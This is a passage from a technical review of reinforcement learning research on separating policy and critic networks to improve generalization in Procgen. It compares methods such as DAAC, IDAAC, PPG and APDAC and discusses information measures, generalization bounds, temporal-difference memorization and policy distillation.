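| Ninja | 7.3 / 5.9 | 8.9 / 6.6 | 8.8 / 6.8 | 8.9 / 6.8 |
| Climber | 6.9 / 5.6 | 10.2 / 2.8 | 10.0 / 7.8 | 10.2 / 8.3 |
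| Plunder | 6.1 / 5.2 | 16.4 / 14.3 | 22.5 / 20.7 | 24.6 / 23.3 |

BigFish fits Raileanu and Fergus's account. PPG and IDAAC reached similar training scores, but IDAAC kept most of its score on unseen levels and PPG lost almost half. Climber is a more extreme case, where PPG matched the best training score but did half as well as PPO on unseen levels. In StarPilot, however, PPG beat IDAAC by ten points on unseen levels and had a small generalization gap, so distilling value into the policy's network did no visible harm.

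IDAAC helped little in Ninja, the game the original argument was based on. It scored 0.9 points more than PPO on unseen levels, but its generalization gap was 2.1, compared with 1.4 for PPO. PLR, a method that changes which levels the agent trains on, had the best score in Ninja, at 7.2.

Plunder and BigFish account for most of DAAC's lead. As a percentage of PPO's score on unseen levels, averaged over the 16 games, PPG scores about 150, DAAC 169 and IDAAC 176. (These differ somewhat from the published averages, so Raileanu and Fergus must have calculated theirs differently.) Without Plunder and BigFish, the averages are 131, 130 and 134. Plunder is also a poor example of better generalization, because PPO scored badly even on the training levels. IDAAC did better there because it learned to play the game, and its gap between training and unseen levels was slightly larger than PPO's (1.3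 against 0.9).

Raileanu and Fergus also tested three simulated control tasks with videos playing in the background, using different videos for training and testing. The videos are irrelevant to the task, so an agent that relies on them should do worse when they change. DAAC and IDAAC beat PPO, PPG and UCB-DrAC on these tasks, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to Procgen.

Two ablations, versions of DAAC with one component changed, help explain why DAAC improves generalization. DVAC keeps the separate critic but trains the policy network to predict value instead of advantage. It generalized worse than DAAC, so DAAC's benefit can't come only from a better-trained critic. AAC uses a single network and adds an advantage output to PPO's usual policy and value outputs. It also did worse than DAAC, so adding advantage prediction to a shared network was not enough. DAAC beat both ablations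 in most games, although all the versions performed similarly in CaveFlyer and Maze.

Neither ablation includes separate networks where the policy network outputs only the policy. Testing that version would show whether the policy network needs to predict advantages.

### Does plain separation work?

Raileanu and Fergus wrote that agents with two plain networks do drastically worse in training, with "no sign of progress on many of the tasks", and gave this as a reason for going beyond that design. They based the claim on one comparison in the appendix to the PPG paper, where Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO with shared and with separate networks. Cobbe and colleagues described sharing features as critical in Procgen and suspected that image observations were the reason.

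Garcin and colleagues found that separating PPO's policy and value networks, without value distillation or advantage prediction, raised scores on both training and unseen levels. The extra weights don't explain the improvement, because the separated agent also beat a shared one with four times as many parameters.

The experiments differed in several ways.

| | Cobbe and colleagues | Garcin and colleagues |
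|---|---|---|
| Training levels | Full distribution | 200 |
| Training steps | 100 million | 25 million |
| Steps collected per round | 65,536 | 16,384 |
| Passes with a shared network | 3 | 3 |
| Passes with separate networks | Presumably 3 for both | 1 for the policy, 9 for the critic |
| Scores reported | Training | Training and unseen levels |

The number of passes is probably the most important difference. A separate critic has to learn its own features, and until it does, its advantage estimates are poor. Making three passes over each batch trains the policy three times on those poor estimates. Under the schedule Garcin and colleagues used, the same as DAAC's, the critic gets three times as much training and the policy a third as much. PPG's results support this explanation, since its policy did best with one pass once the critic had enough training of its own.

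The number of levels may matter too. An agent that sees the same 200 levels repeatedly might learn adequate features from policy gradients alone, while an agent that keeps meeting new levels might need to learn from the critic too. The two teams also used different software, although their learning rates, discount factors and clipping limits were the same.

Neither paper resolves the conflict. Garcin and colleagues cite both earlier papers as reporting that full separation helps. That is true of PPG and DAAC as complete methods, but not of the plain separation in the PPG appendix. Their own comparison changes the schedule as well as the architecture, so some of the improvement may come from the extra critic training. Settling the matter would require training plainly separated agents with each schedule, on 200 levels and on the full distribution.

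Plain separation can work in Procgen, which weakens the case for predicting advantages. Raileanu and Fergus introduced advantage prediction partly because they thought the policy network needed another source of gradients. Garcin and colleagues added it to their separated PPO with DAAC's weight of 0.25 and saw no noticeable change in performance. DVAC's poor results suggest that predicting value from ordinary PPO batches does harm. Together, these findings suggest that DAAC improved on PPO mainly by removing the value gradient and training the critic more, and that predicting advantages contributed little.

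PPG doesn't fit neatly into this account, because it distills value into the policy network and still generalizes well. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the much larger and more varied batches in its auxiliary phase. Their version of PPG scored about 10% higher on unseen levels than the original implementation. A gain of that size would erase IDAAC's lead in the 2021 table, so the ranking of the two methods may depend on details of the code.

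### Separating only the later layers

The policy and critic can also share early layers and split later. Early layers of an image network tend to detect edges and simple shapes, which both can use, while later layers detect objects and larger patterns. *Attention-based Partial Decoupling of Policy and Value for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Nafi, Glasscock and Hsu, 2022) shared the first 10 of 15 convolutional layers and gave the policy and critic five separate layers each. It also added attention modules that learn to strengthen some feature channels and weaken others to the separate branches.

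The APDAC agent scored higher than IDAAC on unseen levels in eight games, lower in six and the same in two. It trained in 3 to 5 hours on one GPU, compared with 5 to 12 hours for IDAAC. Removing the attention modules made little difference overall, so most of the improvement over PPO came from the split between the policy and value networks.

*Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Nafi, Ali and Hsu, 2024) then compared four designs on all 16 games. The policy and value networks shared all 15 convolutional layers, ten, five or none. The fully separate design also included DAAC's advantage output, so it did not test separation alone.

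Sharing ten layers gave the best interquartile mean, an average that leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the runs. Full separation had a slightly higher ordinary mean, which gives more weight to games with very large improvements. Sharing five layers did worse than sharing ten, but if sharing were purely harmful, separating more layers should have improved the results.

Nafi and colleagues suggest that the policy's long separate branch received too little of the value gradient. They tested this with two changes to the five-layer design in four games. Adding an advantage output helped in some games, such as Dodgeball and StarPilot. Training the policy and critic in separate phases, each with its own number of passes, helped in most cases, a further hint that the schedule matters when the two have separate layers.

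Plunder was the only game that clearly needed full separation. In the 2022 experiments, PPO scored 5.4 there, APDAC 6.3 and IDAAC 17.5. The agent has to sink enemy ships before time runs out, and a bar on the screen shows the time left. The bar is very useful for predicting value but less useful for choosing where to shoot. In heat maps, the policy's features responded strongly to the whole bar in the partly shared network, but to the end of the bar and the enemy ships in the fully separate one.

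The bar means the same thing in every level, so relying on it is not memorizing levels. In Plunder, the critic's gradients seem to interfere with learning the task itself, which would explain PPO's low training score. The Ninja argument describes a different problem, although separate networks address both.

Splitting the critic into too many networks can also hurt learning. Liu and colleagues trained a BipedalWalker agent on 100 terrains, and it learned much more slowly when the critic had a whole network for each terrain than when it had one network with a separate output layer per terrain.

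### Where the scores stand now

Researchers still use the 2021 designs. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses DAAC, which has separate networks and an advantage output, for an agent that selects training algorithms and has to generalize to new problems.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports that a new form of Q-learning has an average normalized score of 0.40 on unseen Procgen levels, compared with 0.33 for PPO. On the same scale, the 2021 test scores average about 0.31 for PPO, 0.45 for PPG and 0.50 for IDAAC. The older separated methods, PPG and IDAAC, still compare well with at least one recent method, although the experiments were not identical.

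The results of such comparisons depend on whether the agent samples from the policy's probabilities during the test or always takes the most probable action. Keshari trained PPO agents for 8 million steps and evaluated the same weights both ways. On unseen levels of Miner, the agents averaged 5.93 when sampling and 0.60 when taking the most probable action, while an agent acting at random scored 1.17. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action was better.

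A leading team in the 2020 competition had the same difficulty. Their agent got stuck when it always took the most probable action and died too often when it sampled freely. Sampling with a stronger preference for the more probable actions improved its scores in every game.

DAAC's released code chooses actions by sampling, as do nearly all the Procgen programs Keshari examined. Liu and colleagues instead took the most probable action when they evaluated agents on training levels, and they mixed easy levels with hard ones. On unseen levels, their shared-critic agents scored 0.53 in Miner, compared with 8.4 for PPO in the 2021 results. Their 40.8% improvement from separate output layers is therefore over a much weaker baseline, and their raw scores don't show whether their critic would beat DAAC or PPG.

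Some of the 2021 results also look different when compared with random play. In Heist, IDAAC scored 3.5 on unseen levels, 40% higher than PPO's 2.5. Keshari's random agent scored 3.15, so PPO did worse than random play and IDAAC only slightly better.

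## What does each network represent once they are separated?

Benchmark scores show whether separating the policy and the critic helps, but not what the two networks learn. Garcin and colleagues therefore measured what information about the game the networks' features contained after training. They trained PPO, PPG and DCPG, a close variant of PPG that uses delayed value targets, on 200 levels of each Procgen game, with shared and with separate networks.

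### Four measures

All four measures are forms of mutual information, or how much one thing reveals about another, measured here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). One nat of information about the level cuts the effective number of candidates by a factor of about 2.7, from 200 to 74, and features that always identify the level carry 5.3 nats.

In the formulas, $Z$ stands for the features of one observation and $Z'$ for the features of the next.

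- **Level identity, $I(Z;L)$.** Features that encode the background colour would score highly if each level had its own colour.
- **Value, $I(Z;V)$.** Here $V$ is the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect, not the critic's prediction of it.
- **Action, $I((Z,Z');A)$.** If two successive sets of features show the player rising, an observer can infer that the agent jumped.
- **Consecutive observations, $I(Z;Z')$.** Features that track progress through a level make it easy to tell two neighbouring frames from two unrelated ones.

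They estimated each quantity from 4,096 sampled time steps, using the distances between nearby points in feature space. All the samples came from training levels, so the measures show what the networks learned to extract there, but not how the features behave on unseen levels.

The table shows how each measure changed when PPO's shared network was replaced by two separate ones.

| Information about | Policy | Critic |
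|---|---|---|
| Level identity | −20% | +35% |
| Value | +37% | +41% |
| Action taken between two observations | +23% | −48% |
| Which observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The largest percentage changes come from a small base. In Garcin and colleagues' charts, level identity scores between roughly 2 and 3.5 nats, while the measure for consecutive observations runs from about 0 to 0.6. The critic's 324% gain is therefore modest in absolute terms. The policy's 96% loss means that its features contain almost no information about which frame follows which.

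The policy's features became more informative about actions and less informative about the level, while the critic's did the opposite. The policy's features also contained 37% more information about value. This increase is harder to explain, because no gradient from the critic's loss reaches the policy's features when the networks are separate, which might be expected to reduce that information.

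The separated agent outperformed even a shared agent with four times as many parameters, so limited capacity is unlikely to be the main reason the shared network performs worse.

An earlier experiment in CoinRun also suggests that values are more level-specific than actions. In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) divided 500 training levels into subsets that shared one representation but had separate output layers for policy and value. When an average of all the policies collected the experience, the value layers varied more across subsets than the policy layers, which had a cosine similarity of around 0.92 (1 means the weights point in the same direction).

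Garcin and colleagues also proved that features preserve the Markov property if they keep all the available information about both actions and consecutive observations. The Markov property means that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next, without earlier history. Neither separated network came close to keeping both kinds of information, and agents whose features scored higher on the two measures combined didn't perform noticeably better. Playing Procgen well doesn't seem to require features that would also serve as a model of the game.

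### Two ideal representations

The critic does not always need everything the policy needs plus some facts about the level, although the opposite changes in the table might suggest that it does. Garcin and colleagues constructed a counterexample.

An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns a higher reward for a correct decision than for a mistake. Accepting a defective part ends the episode, which otherwise continues until the last part. The part specifications, the number of parts and their order vary between levels. The agent can see the specifications, the parts on the line and the part it is inspecting.

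They define an ideal representation as one that allows the lowest possible loss while distinguishing as few cases as possible. The policy only needs to distinguish "accept this part" from "reject this part". The critic has to predict future reward. If a correct decision earns 1, a mistake earns 0 and there is no discounting, the value under a perfect policy is the number of parts left.

| Part being inspected | Parts left | Policy's ideal feature | Critic's ideal feature |
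|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | Accept | 3 |
| Defective | 3 | Reject | 3 |
| Good | 1 | Accept | 1 |
| Defective | 1 | Reject | 1 |

Neither feature can be worked out from the other. The critic's ideal feature doesn't indicate whether the part is defective, which is all the policy needs. In the Ninja example, the critic needed extra information about the level, whereas here the policy and the critic need entirely different information.

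A policy that receives only the critic's feature would do badly. Suppose half the parts are defective and the line holds ten. Its best strategy is to reject everything, which keeps the episode going and earns 5 points on average, compared with 10 for a policy that observes the part itself. The best strategy depends on how common defects are, although Garcin and colleagues describe constant rejection as the best response in general. If only one part in five is defective, the best strategy is to reject while eight or more parts remain and then accept the rest, which earns about 3.8 points on average.

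The example also reproduces most of the measured pattern. If defects occur at random, knowing that the current part should be accepted doesn't help predict whether the next one should be, so the policy's ideal features carry no information about which observations are consecutive. The critic's features count down from 3 to 2 to 1, so each one predicts the next. They also carry some information about the level, because only a long level can have a value of 10.

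Even the policy's ideal features may contain some level information. If one level has many more defective parts than the others, "reject" comes up more often there, so each "reject" is weak evidence that the policy is in that level. Removing all level information would then make the policy worse.

Garcin and colleagues conclude that a shared network generally can't provide an ideal representation for both the policy and the critic, partly because their definition requires the representation to be as small as possible. With ten parts, a shared network could still distinguish all 20 combinations of decision and parts left, and both outputs would then be perfect. In practice, this depends on whether training produces such features. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when the critic's loss dominates, the shared features may suit value prediction but serve the policy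 poorly.

### Does level information cause the generalization gap?

Garcin and colleagues relate the policy's level information to the generalization gap through an upper bound:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z;L)}$$

Here $Z$ is the policy's features, $|L|$ is the number of training levels, and $D$ is a number large enough that every value lies between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. If values range from 0 to 10, then $D = 20$. With 200 training levels and 1 nat of level information, the bound is

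$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 400}{200} \times 1} = \sqrt{4} = 2$$

so the gap can be at most 2 points. With 10,000 training levels and the same information, the limit falls to about 0.28. At the 2 to 3.5 nats measured in Procgen, 200 levels give a limit of between 2.8 and 3.7 points. For comparison, PPO's gap in Ninja was 1.4.

The actual gap may be anywhere below its upper bound. An agent with 3 nats of level information and no gap satisfies the formula, and so does an agent with 1 nat and a gap of 1.5. For instance, a network may encode the background colour without using it to choose actions.

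The derivation of the bound also has a problem. Bertran and colleagues proved the original version using the information between the learned policy and the set of levels it trained on, which measures how much the policy would change if it had trained on different levels. Garcin and colleagues replaced this with the information that features carry about which training level a frame comes from, arguing that a policy can't contain more information than the features it uses. But these are different quantities, and the new one can be zero even when there is a gap.

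Suppose the screen is always blank, and each level gives a reward of 10 for going either left or right, with equal probability. Left might be the rewarded direction in 106 of 200 training levels. A policy that learns always to go left then averages 5.3 on those levels and 5 on unseen ones. This gap of 0.3 exists even though the policy's features are constant and so carry no level information. It is therefore safer to treat the formula as a reason to measure level information than as a guarantee about the gap.

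Experiments provide better evidence of a link. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (Garcin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) found that shared PPO networks with more level information tended to have larger generalization gaps across all the Procgen games and training methods tested. Choosing training levels to keep level information low produced the smallest gap of any method compared, but it hurt performance on the training levels so much that the agents did worse overall. Choosing levels with a high value loss, as PLR does, reduced the gap and slightly improved training.

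Other results show that level information is a poor guide to which agent plays best. In the 2025 study, Garcin and colleagues calculated what share of the level information in the images the policy's features retained. The share was 65% for PPO with a shared network and 52% with separate networks, which fits the idea that retaining less is better. But it was 76% for PPG with separate networks, which performed better than PPO. Training PPG's policy network to predict advantages lowered the share to 63% without noticeably changing performance.

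A policy may also learn to identify levels even with no value gradient in its network, because doing so can increase reward on the training levels. Bertran and colleagues compare an agent trained on a fixed set of levels to a speedrunner, a player who has memorized a game to finish it as fast as possible. An agent that recognizes a level can take a running jump because it has learned that the landing spot is safe, but doing the same on a new level is risky.

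### When learning to predict value helps the policy

Results seem to conflict on whether value information helps or harms the policy. PPG distills value into the policy's features and generalizes well, yet Raileanu and Fergus found that PPO agents with a higher value loss generalized better.

Garcin and colleagues resolve this by dividing value information into two parts:

$$I(Z;V) = \underbrace{I(Z;V \mid L)}_{\text{level-invariant}} + \underbrace{I(Z;L) - I(Z;L \mid V)}_{\text{level-specific}}$$

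The level-invariant part helps predict value even when the level is already known. In a platform game, an enemy close ahead might lower the value in every level, and a feature that detects enemies is also useful for choosing actions. The level-specific part predicts value by telling levels apart, for example by their background colour in Ninja. Increasing this part, with everything else held fixed, provably increases the level information in the features.

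Whether a network learns features that predict value across levels or features that identify particular levels probably depends on the data behind each update. In the experiments, a PPO batch held 16,384 steps, and a network can reduce its value loss on such a batch by recognizing the levels in it. PPG's auxiliary phase used the data from 32 rounds, or about 524,000 steps. The network then has many more situations to fit, which should favor features that predict value across levels.

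To test this, they varied the size of PPG's auxiliary batch. Performance and value information increased only when the batches were large and diverse. Level information also rose in PPG, but mainly because of the number of additional gradient updates. PPG made four times as many distillation updates as PPO with a shared network, which would explain how its policy could hold more level information and still play better.

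*PPG Reloaded* (2023) had already reached a similar conclusion from experiments on all 16 Procgen games. PPG's designers had emphasized distilling value only occasionally and reusing value data many times. In the 2023 experiments, frequent distillation and little reuse worked equally well, provided that the data stayed diverse and the penalty on changing the policy stayed strong. The timing of the value gradient therefore seems to matter mainly because waiting lets more varied data accumulate.

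Side tasks other than value prediction followed a related pattern. Training the policy's features to predict the game's dynamics tended to help PPG and DCPG, which use large batches, but not PPO. Data augmentation, which alters the training images and so makes any batch more varied, helped all three. MICo, a side task that arranges features according to differences in value, generally hurt performance. It raised the share of level information in the features from 52% to 85% when applied to PPO's policy.

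Garcin and colleagues therefore suggest that the policy benefits from level-invariant information about almost anything, and that the choice between predicting value and predicting dynamics matters less. This remains a hypothesis because their four measures don't separate the level-invariant part of value information from the level-specific part. They inferred the difference from how the totals changed with batch size.

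### How a separate critic still influences the policy

Separated PPO does no distillation, so distillation can't explain why the policy's value information rose by 37% in PPO. The remaining explanation is the advantage estimates. Garcin and colleagues considered whether the estimates train the policy network to extract more value information from each image, or change how the agent plays so that it collects images containing more of it.

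The results suggest that the policy network's features contained more information about value after separation because the data had changed. The images themselves contained more of this information, and the share that the features retained hardly changed, at 89% with a shared network and 90% with separate ones.

This does not seem to be just a side effect of better play, because changing only the critic's training had similar effects without it. Adding MICo to the critic usually increased the value information in the images, and adding dynamics prediction increased their information about actions. Better play could still contribute, since an agent that gets further sees more stages of each level, and its returns may become easier to predict from the screen. Garcin and colleagues report that the critic's influence on data collection generally made performance worse.

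The measurements for level identity fit less well. Adding MICo to PPO's critic raised the share of level information in the policy's features from 52% to 60%, with a standard error of about 3 points on each figure. The policy doesn't choose which level it plays, and the level information in the images did not change significantly, so some of the increase may have come from the advantages changing what the policy network extracts.

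A critic can change which actions an agent tries even if it doesn't change which action is best. Suppose going left gives a reward of 10, going right gives a reward of 9, and the training algorithm subtracts the critic's prediction from the reward the agent receives.

| Critic's prediction | Score for left | Score for right | Effect of one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2 | +1 | Whichever action the agent tried becomes more likely |
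| 9.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Left becomes more likely either way |
| 12 | −2 | −3 | Whichever action the agent tried becomes less likely |

With a prediction of 8, an agent that happens to try right will probably try it again, which *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls committal behaviour. With a prediction of 12, the agent becomes less likely to repeat whatever it has just done, which is non-committal behaviour. The paper shows that the two can occur even when the updates are equally noisy. In this example, the average update is the same in all three rows, but the agent's early choices differ, and so does the data it learns from next.

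Liu and colleagues tested the critic's influence more cleanly by giving environment labels only to the critic. In one experiment, they trained separate policy and critic networks on simulated robots, each in ten versions with different body masses. The observations didn't include mass. A critic without the label tended to give lighter bodies positive advantages and heavier ones negative advantages. In HalfCheetah, a running task, giving the critic the label raised the average return from about 2,050 to 2,600. These returns come from the training versions, so they show an effect on learning, not on generalization.

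The critic can also influence data collection in methods that, unlike PPO, store and reuse past experience. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) studied one such method, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which has separate networks for the policy and critics. When they shrank the policy to as little as 1% of its original weights without shrinking the critics, performance fell and the critics overfitted more.

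Small policies did worse partly because of the data they collected. A full-sized policy trained on a small policy's data also did worse, while the smallest policy generally improved when trained on a full-sized policy's data. With small policies, the critics' estimates were too low and the agents tried a narrower range of actions.

SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to limit overestimation. When Mastikhina and colleagues used the average or the higher estimate instead, the small policies recovered much of their performance. In one hopping task, these policies sometimes did better than the full-sized policy trained the usual way. The effect was weaker when the agents learned from images.

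## Does the way value functions are trained make them memorize?

In some tasks, such as games that show the whole level on screen, predicting value may take no more information than choosing an action. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) argues that critics may memorize even in these tasks, because temporal-difference learning makes a critic fit abrupt differences between states before it fits the overall shape of the value function.

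### What a critic learns first

In the simplified CoinRun with three platforms, the critic learns about the last platform first. Suppose it starts by predicting 0 everywhere and fits its targets exactly in each pass of training. A platform's target is the average reward for acting there plus 0.9 times the average prediction for the next state. In the first pass, only the last platform has a target above 0, because only a jump from there earns a reward. The middle platform's target rises above 0 in the second pass, and the first platform's in the third.

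| Pass | First platform | Middle platform | Last platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.76 | 8.00 |
| 3 | 4.15 | 5.76 | 8.00 |

The true values rise gradually, but the first targets jump from 0 to 8 between neighbouring platforms. If the critic trained on full returns instead, its targets would average 4.15, 5.76 and 8 from the start.

Lyle and colleagues call a value function smooth if each state's value is close to the average value one step later. To compare how fast a critic corrects smooth and jagged errors, they used the transition matrix, which lists the probability of moving from each state to every other state under the current policy. An eigenvector of this matrix assigns each state a number such that the average number one step later equals the current state's number times a constant $\mu$, the eigenvalue. An eigenvector with $\mu$ near 1 changes little from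 one state to the next, while one with a negative $\mu$ tends to switch sign at every step.

The critic's error is a sum of such patterns. If $e_i(t)$ is the size of pattern $i$ in the error after training for time $t$, then under temporal-difference learning

$$e_i(t) = e_i(0)\,\exp\big(-t(1-\gamma\mu_i)\big)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a smooth error pattern with $\mu = 0.95$ shrinks at a rate of 0.0595, and a jagged one with $\mu = -0.5$ shrinks at a rate of 1.495, about 25 times faster. By the time the smooth error has halved, the jagged error has shrunk by a factor of more than 30 million.

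This happens because a critic's targets contain its own predictions. If every prediction is too high by 1, every target is too high by 0.99, and the difference that drives learning is only 0.01. If the errors alternate between +1 and −1, each target is wrong by 0.99 in the opposite direction, and the difference is 1.99. Full returns contain no predictions, so a critic trained on them reduces every pattern of error at the same rate, as $\exp(-t)$.

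This result applies to a lookup table with one entry per state, under a fixed policy. It also assumes that the transition matrix has a full set of eigenvectors with real eigenvalues. This assumption fails in the three-platform example and in levels where the agent never returns to a state. In both cases, rewards still spread backwards one step at a time, but the formula for the rates doesn't apply.

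A lookup table can't generalize at all, so the argument doesn't apply directly to neural networks, which tend to give similar outputs for similar images. This tendency suits the smooth part of a value function. Lyle and colleagues argue that a network trained first on jagged targets learns to treat neighbouring states separately, and keeps doing so later. In one test, they trained networks on rapidly oscillating functions and then on a value function. The networks' predictions were poor for states between the training states.

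They also tried a kernel method, which generalizes using a fixed measure of similarity between states. They trained it on some of the states in randomly generated environments. Adding training data improved its predictions for the remaining states when the targets added up rewards over many steps, but not when they covered only a few.

Weak generalization can also make training more stable. In a ring of 50 states, 40 of them in the training set, a kernel that generalized broadly produced errors that kept growing under temporal-difference learning with $\gamma = 0.99$, but not when it was trained on full returns.

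### Measuring memorization with update rank

To measure how far a network generalizes between states, Lyle and colleagues take a sample of transitions, perform one training step on transition $i$, and record how much the prediction for each state $x_j$ changes:

$$A_{ij} = V_{\theta_i}(x_j) - V_\theta(x_j)$$

Here $\theta$ are the original weights and $\theta_i$ are the weights after the step. The update rank is the number of singular values of the matrix $A$ that exceed a tenth of the largest one, which leaves out negligible directions. A high update rank suggests memorization. In a lookup table, each step changes only one entry, so $A$ is diagonal and has full rank. If the network had a single weight, every step would change all the predictions in the same proportions, and the rank would be 1.

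They first measured the update rank on Atari games, using deep Q-networks, which predict Q for each action and choose the action with the highest prediction. In games with frequent rewards, the update rank started low and rose considerably within 5 million frames. These networks ended up generalizing less between states than networks with random weights. Without rewards, the targets have no jagged part, and the update rank stayed low.

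They then trained PPO and DAAC on 10 levels of each Procgen game. DAAC's separate critic had the highest update rank early in training in every game, and often throughout. Early in training, DAAC's policy, which receives no gradients from the critic's loss, had a lower update rank than PPO's policy in several games, including BigFish, Heist and Miner.

The gap between critics and policies is hard to interpret because the two were measured differently. For a policy, Lyle and colleagues recorded only the size of the change in the action probabilities, not its direction. Suppose each training step moves each prediction up or down by 1 at random. The matrix of signed changes has a high rank, but the matrix of their sizes is all ones and has rank 1. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference in measurement. If the agents used the published settings, DAAC's critic also makes nine passes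 over each batch, while its policy makes only one. The comparison between the two policies avoids the sign problem.

Temporal-difference learning doesn't seem to be the only cause of a high update rank. Lyle and colleagues trained new networks to copy the Q-values of already trained Atari agents. These networks had fixed targets, and their update rank started well below that of the original agents, but it still rose during training. Networks that copied advantages instead had the lowest update rank, which fits the Ninja example, where advantages barely differed between levels.

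Lyle (2022) points out in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* that update rank is also limited in scope, because it measures generalization only between observations from the training levels. A network may behave differently in levels that look different.

### What DAAC's critic learned to predict

Lyle and colleagues describe DAAC's critic as trained only by temporal differences, but Raileanu and Fergus define its target as the total discounted reward from the rest of the episode. If the critic were trained on that total, the eigenvector analysis would predict no preference for jagged patterns, and the critic's high update rank would need another explanation.

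The training details suggest something in between. Each copy of the game runs for only 256 steps per round, so many episodes are unfinished when that round's training begins, and some estimate has to replace the missing rewards. Raileanu and Fergus built DAAC on Ilya Kostrikov's PPO program. Moon, Lee and Song (2022) used the same program in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, and they give the value target as $\hat{A}_t + V(s_t)$, with $\lambda = 0.95$ in the advantage estimate. If DAAC kept this target, its critic learned partly from its own predictions, as Lyle and colleagues state.

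However, this kind of target makes the effect much weaker. Repeating the eigenvector calculation with it gives a rate of

$$\frac{1-\gamma\mu}{1-\gamma\lambda\mu}$$

The table compares the rates for $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Target | Smooth error ($\mu = 0.95$) | Jagged error ($\mu = -0.5$) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step temporal difference | 0.06 | 1.50 | 25 |
| $\hat{A}_t + V(s_t)$ with $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.56 | 1.02 | 1.8 |
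| Full return | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the three platforms, if the critic starts at 0 and $\lambda$ is 0.95, the average targets in the first pass are 3.74, 5.47 and 8, already close to the true values. The smoothest error, which is constant across all states, still shrinks about six times more slowly than the jagged one.

The eigenvector effect should therefore be strong in deep Q-networks, which use one-step targets, and fairly weak in PPO and DAAC. The high update rank of DAAC's critic may be due more to level-specific values or to the extra passes. One could test this directly by training critics that differ only in $\lambda$, then comparing their update ranks and the agents' scores on unseen levels. Existing software already supports this kind of training. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to training language models, describes an option that sets $\lambda$ to 1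 for the critic's targets while using a lower value for the policy's advantages.

### Copying a finished policy into a new network

If early value targets harm a shared network's features, a new network that learns only the trained policy should avoid that harm. Lyle and colleagues tested this with policy distillation. They recorded trained PPO agents playing Procgen and trained new networks to reproduce the agents' action probabilities, without any value targets. On unseen levels, the new networks did significantly better than the original agents in BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight.

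Lyle's thesis describes these results more cautiously. Distillation slightly reduced the generalization gap in most games, with Maze a notable exception. The effect was mixed in games where the gap was large. In two games where PPO had almost no gap, the distilled copies scored higher on both training and unseen levels. In those games, PPO's training seems to have limited its performance even on the levels it trained on.

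Lyle and colleagues compared copying an Atari agent's Q-values with copying its actions. Both kinds of copy chose actions more consistently than the original agent when the researchers added noise to the image or blended two images. The copies trained on actions were the most robust, and they matched or nearly matched the original's score in three of four games. This is some evidence that actions are easier targets to generalize from than values, even when neither target changes during training.

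These experiments can't isolate the effect of temporal-difference learning, because distillation changes several things at once. The new network has fixed targets and learns from a finished policy's behaviour from the beginning, whereas PPO's policy and data keep changing. Lyle and colleagues credit both the fixed targets and the absence of value gradients. Distilling DAAC's policy would help separate the two, because DAAC's policy network never received value gradients. If the distilled copies improved just as much, removing those gradients could not explain the improvement.

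More recent work suggests that distillation can help for reasons unrelated to the critic. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the theory of Lyle and colleagues explains the benefit only indirectly. They studied tasks that are transformed versions of one another, such as rotations, and averaged the outputs of $N$ copies. Their bound on how far the average falls short of the best policy in new tasks has the form

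$$J^* - J_N \le K\left(\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $\kappa$ measures how poorly the training tasks cover the full range of transformations. The remaining symbols are factors that depend on the task, the networks and the data. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and an original policy that is optimal in the training tasks. It makes no assumption about whether a critic had damaged the original network.

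Weltevrede and colleagues tested both terms on a simulated robot arm whose shoulder could sit at any angle around a target. Single copies trained on two, four and eight angles had average returns of 0.39, 0.78 and 1.11 at new angles, compared with about 1.17 at the training angles. With four training angles, averaging 10 copies raised the test return from 0.78 to 0.86, and averaging 100 raised it to 0.98.

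More varied data can also come from the same training levels. In Four Rooms, a grid world, the original PPO agent scored 0.92 in training and 0.74 on unseen layouts. Weltevrede and colleagues recorded it playing from additional starting positions in the training layouts and trained ten copies on the recordings. Together, the copies did significantly better than the original on unseen layouts, though the method required about 12% more steps in the environment. An improvement after distillation is therefore weak evidence that temporal-difference learning had harmed generalization.

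### Training the critic later and on more data

Moon and colleagues also argue that critics memorize, but they place the problem in training on many levels with little data from each. Their measure, stiffness, indicates whether a training step that improves the prediction for one state also improves it for another. If $g(s)$ is the gradient of the critic's squared error in state $s$, then

$$\rho(s,s') = \frac{g(s)\cdot g(s')}{\|g(s)\|\,\|g(s')\|}$$

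A stiffness of 1 between two states means training on either one would change the weights in the same way, and −1 means it would change them in opposite ways. Moon and colleagues trained PPG agents on between 1 and 200 levels for 8 million steps and averaged the stiffness over all pairs among 16,384 states. In most Procgen games, the average fell as the number of levels rose. They concluded that critics trained on more levels memorize more.

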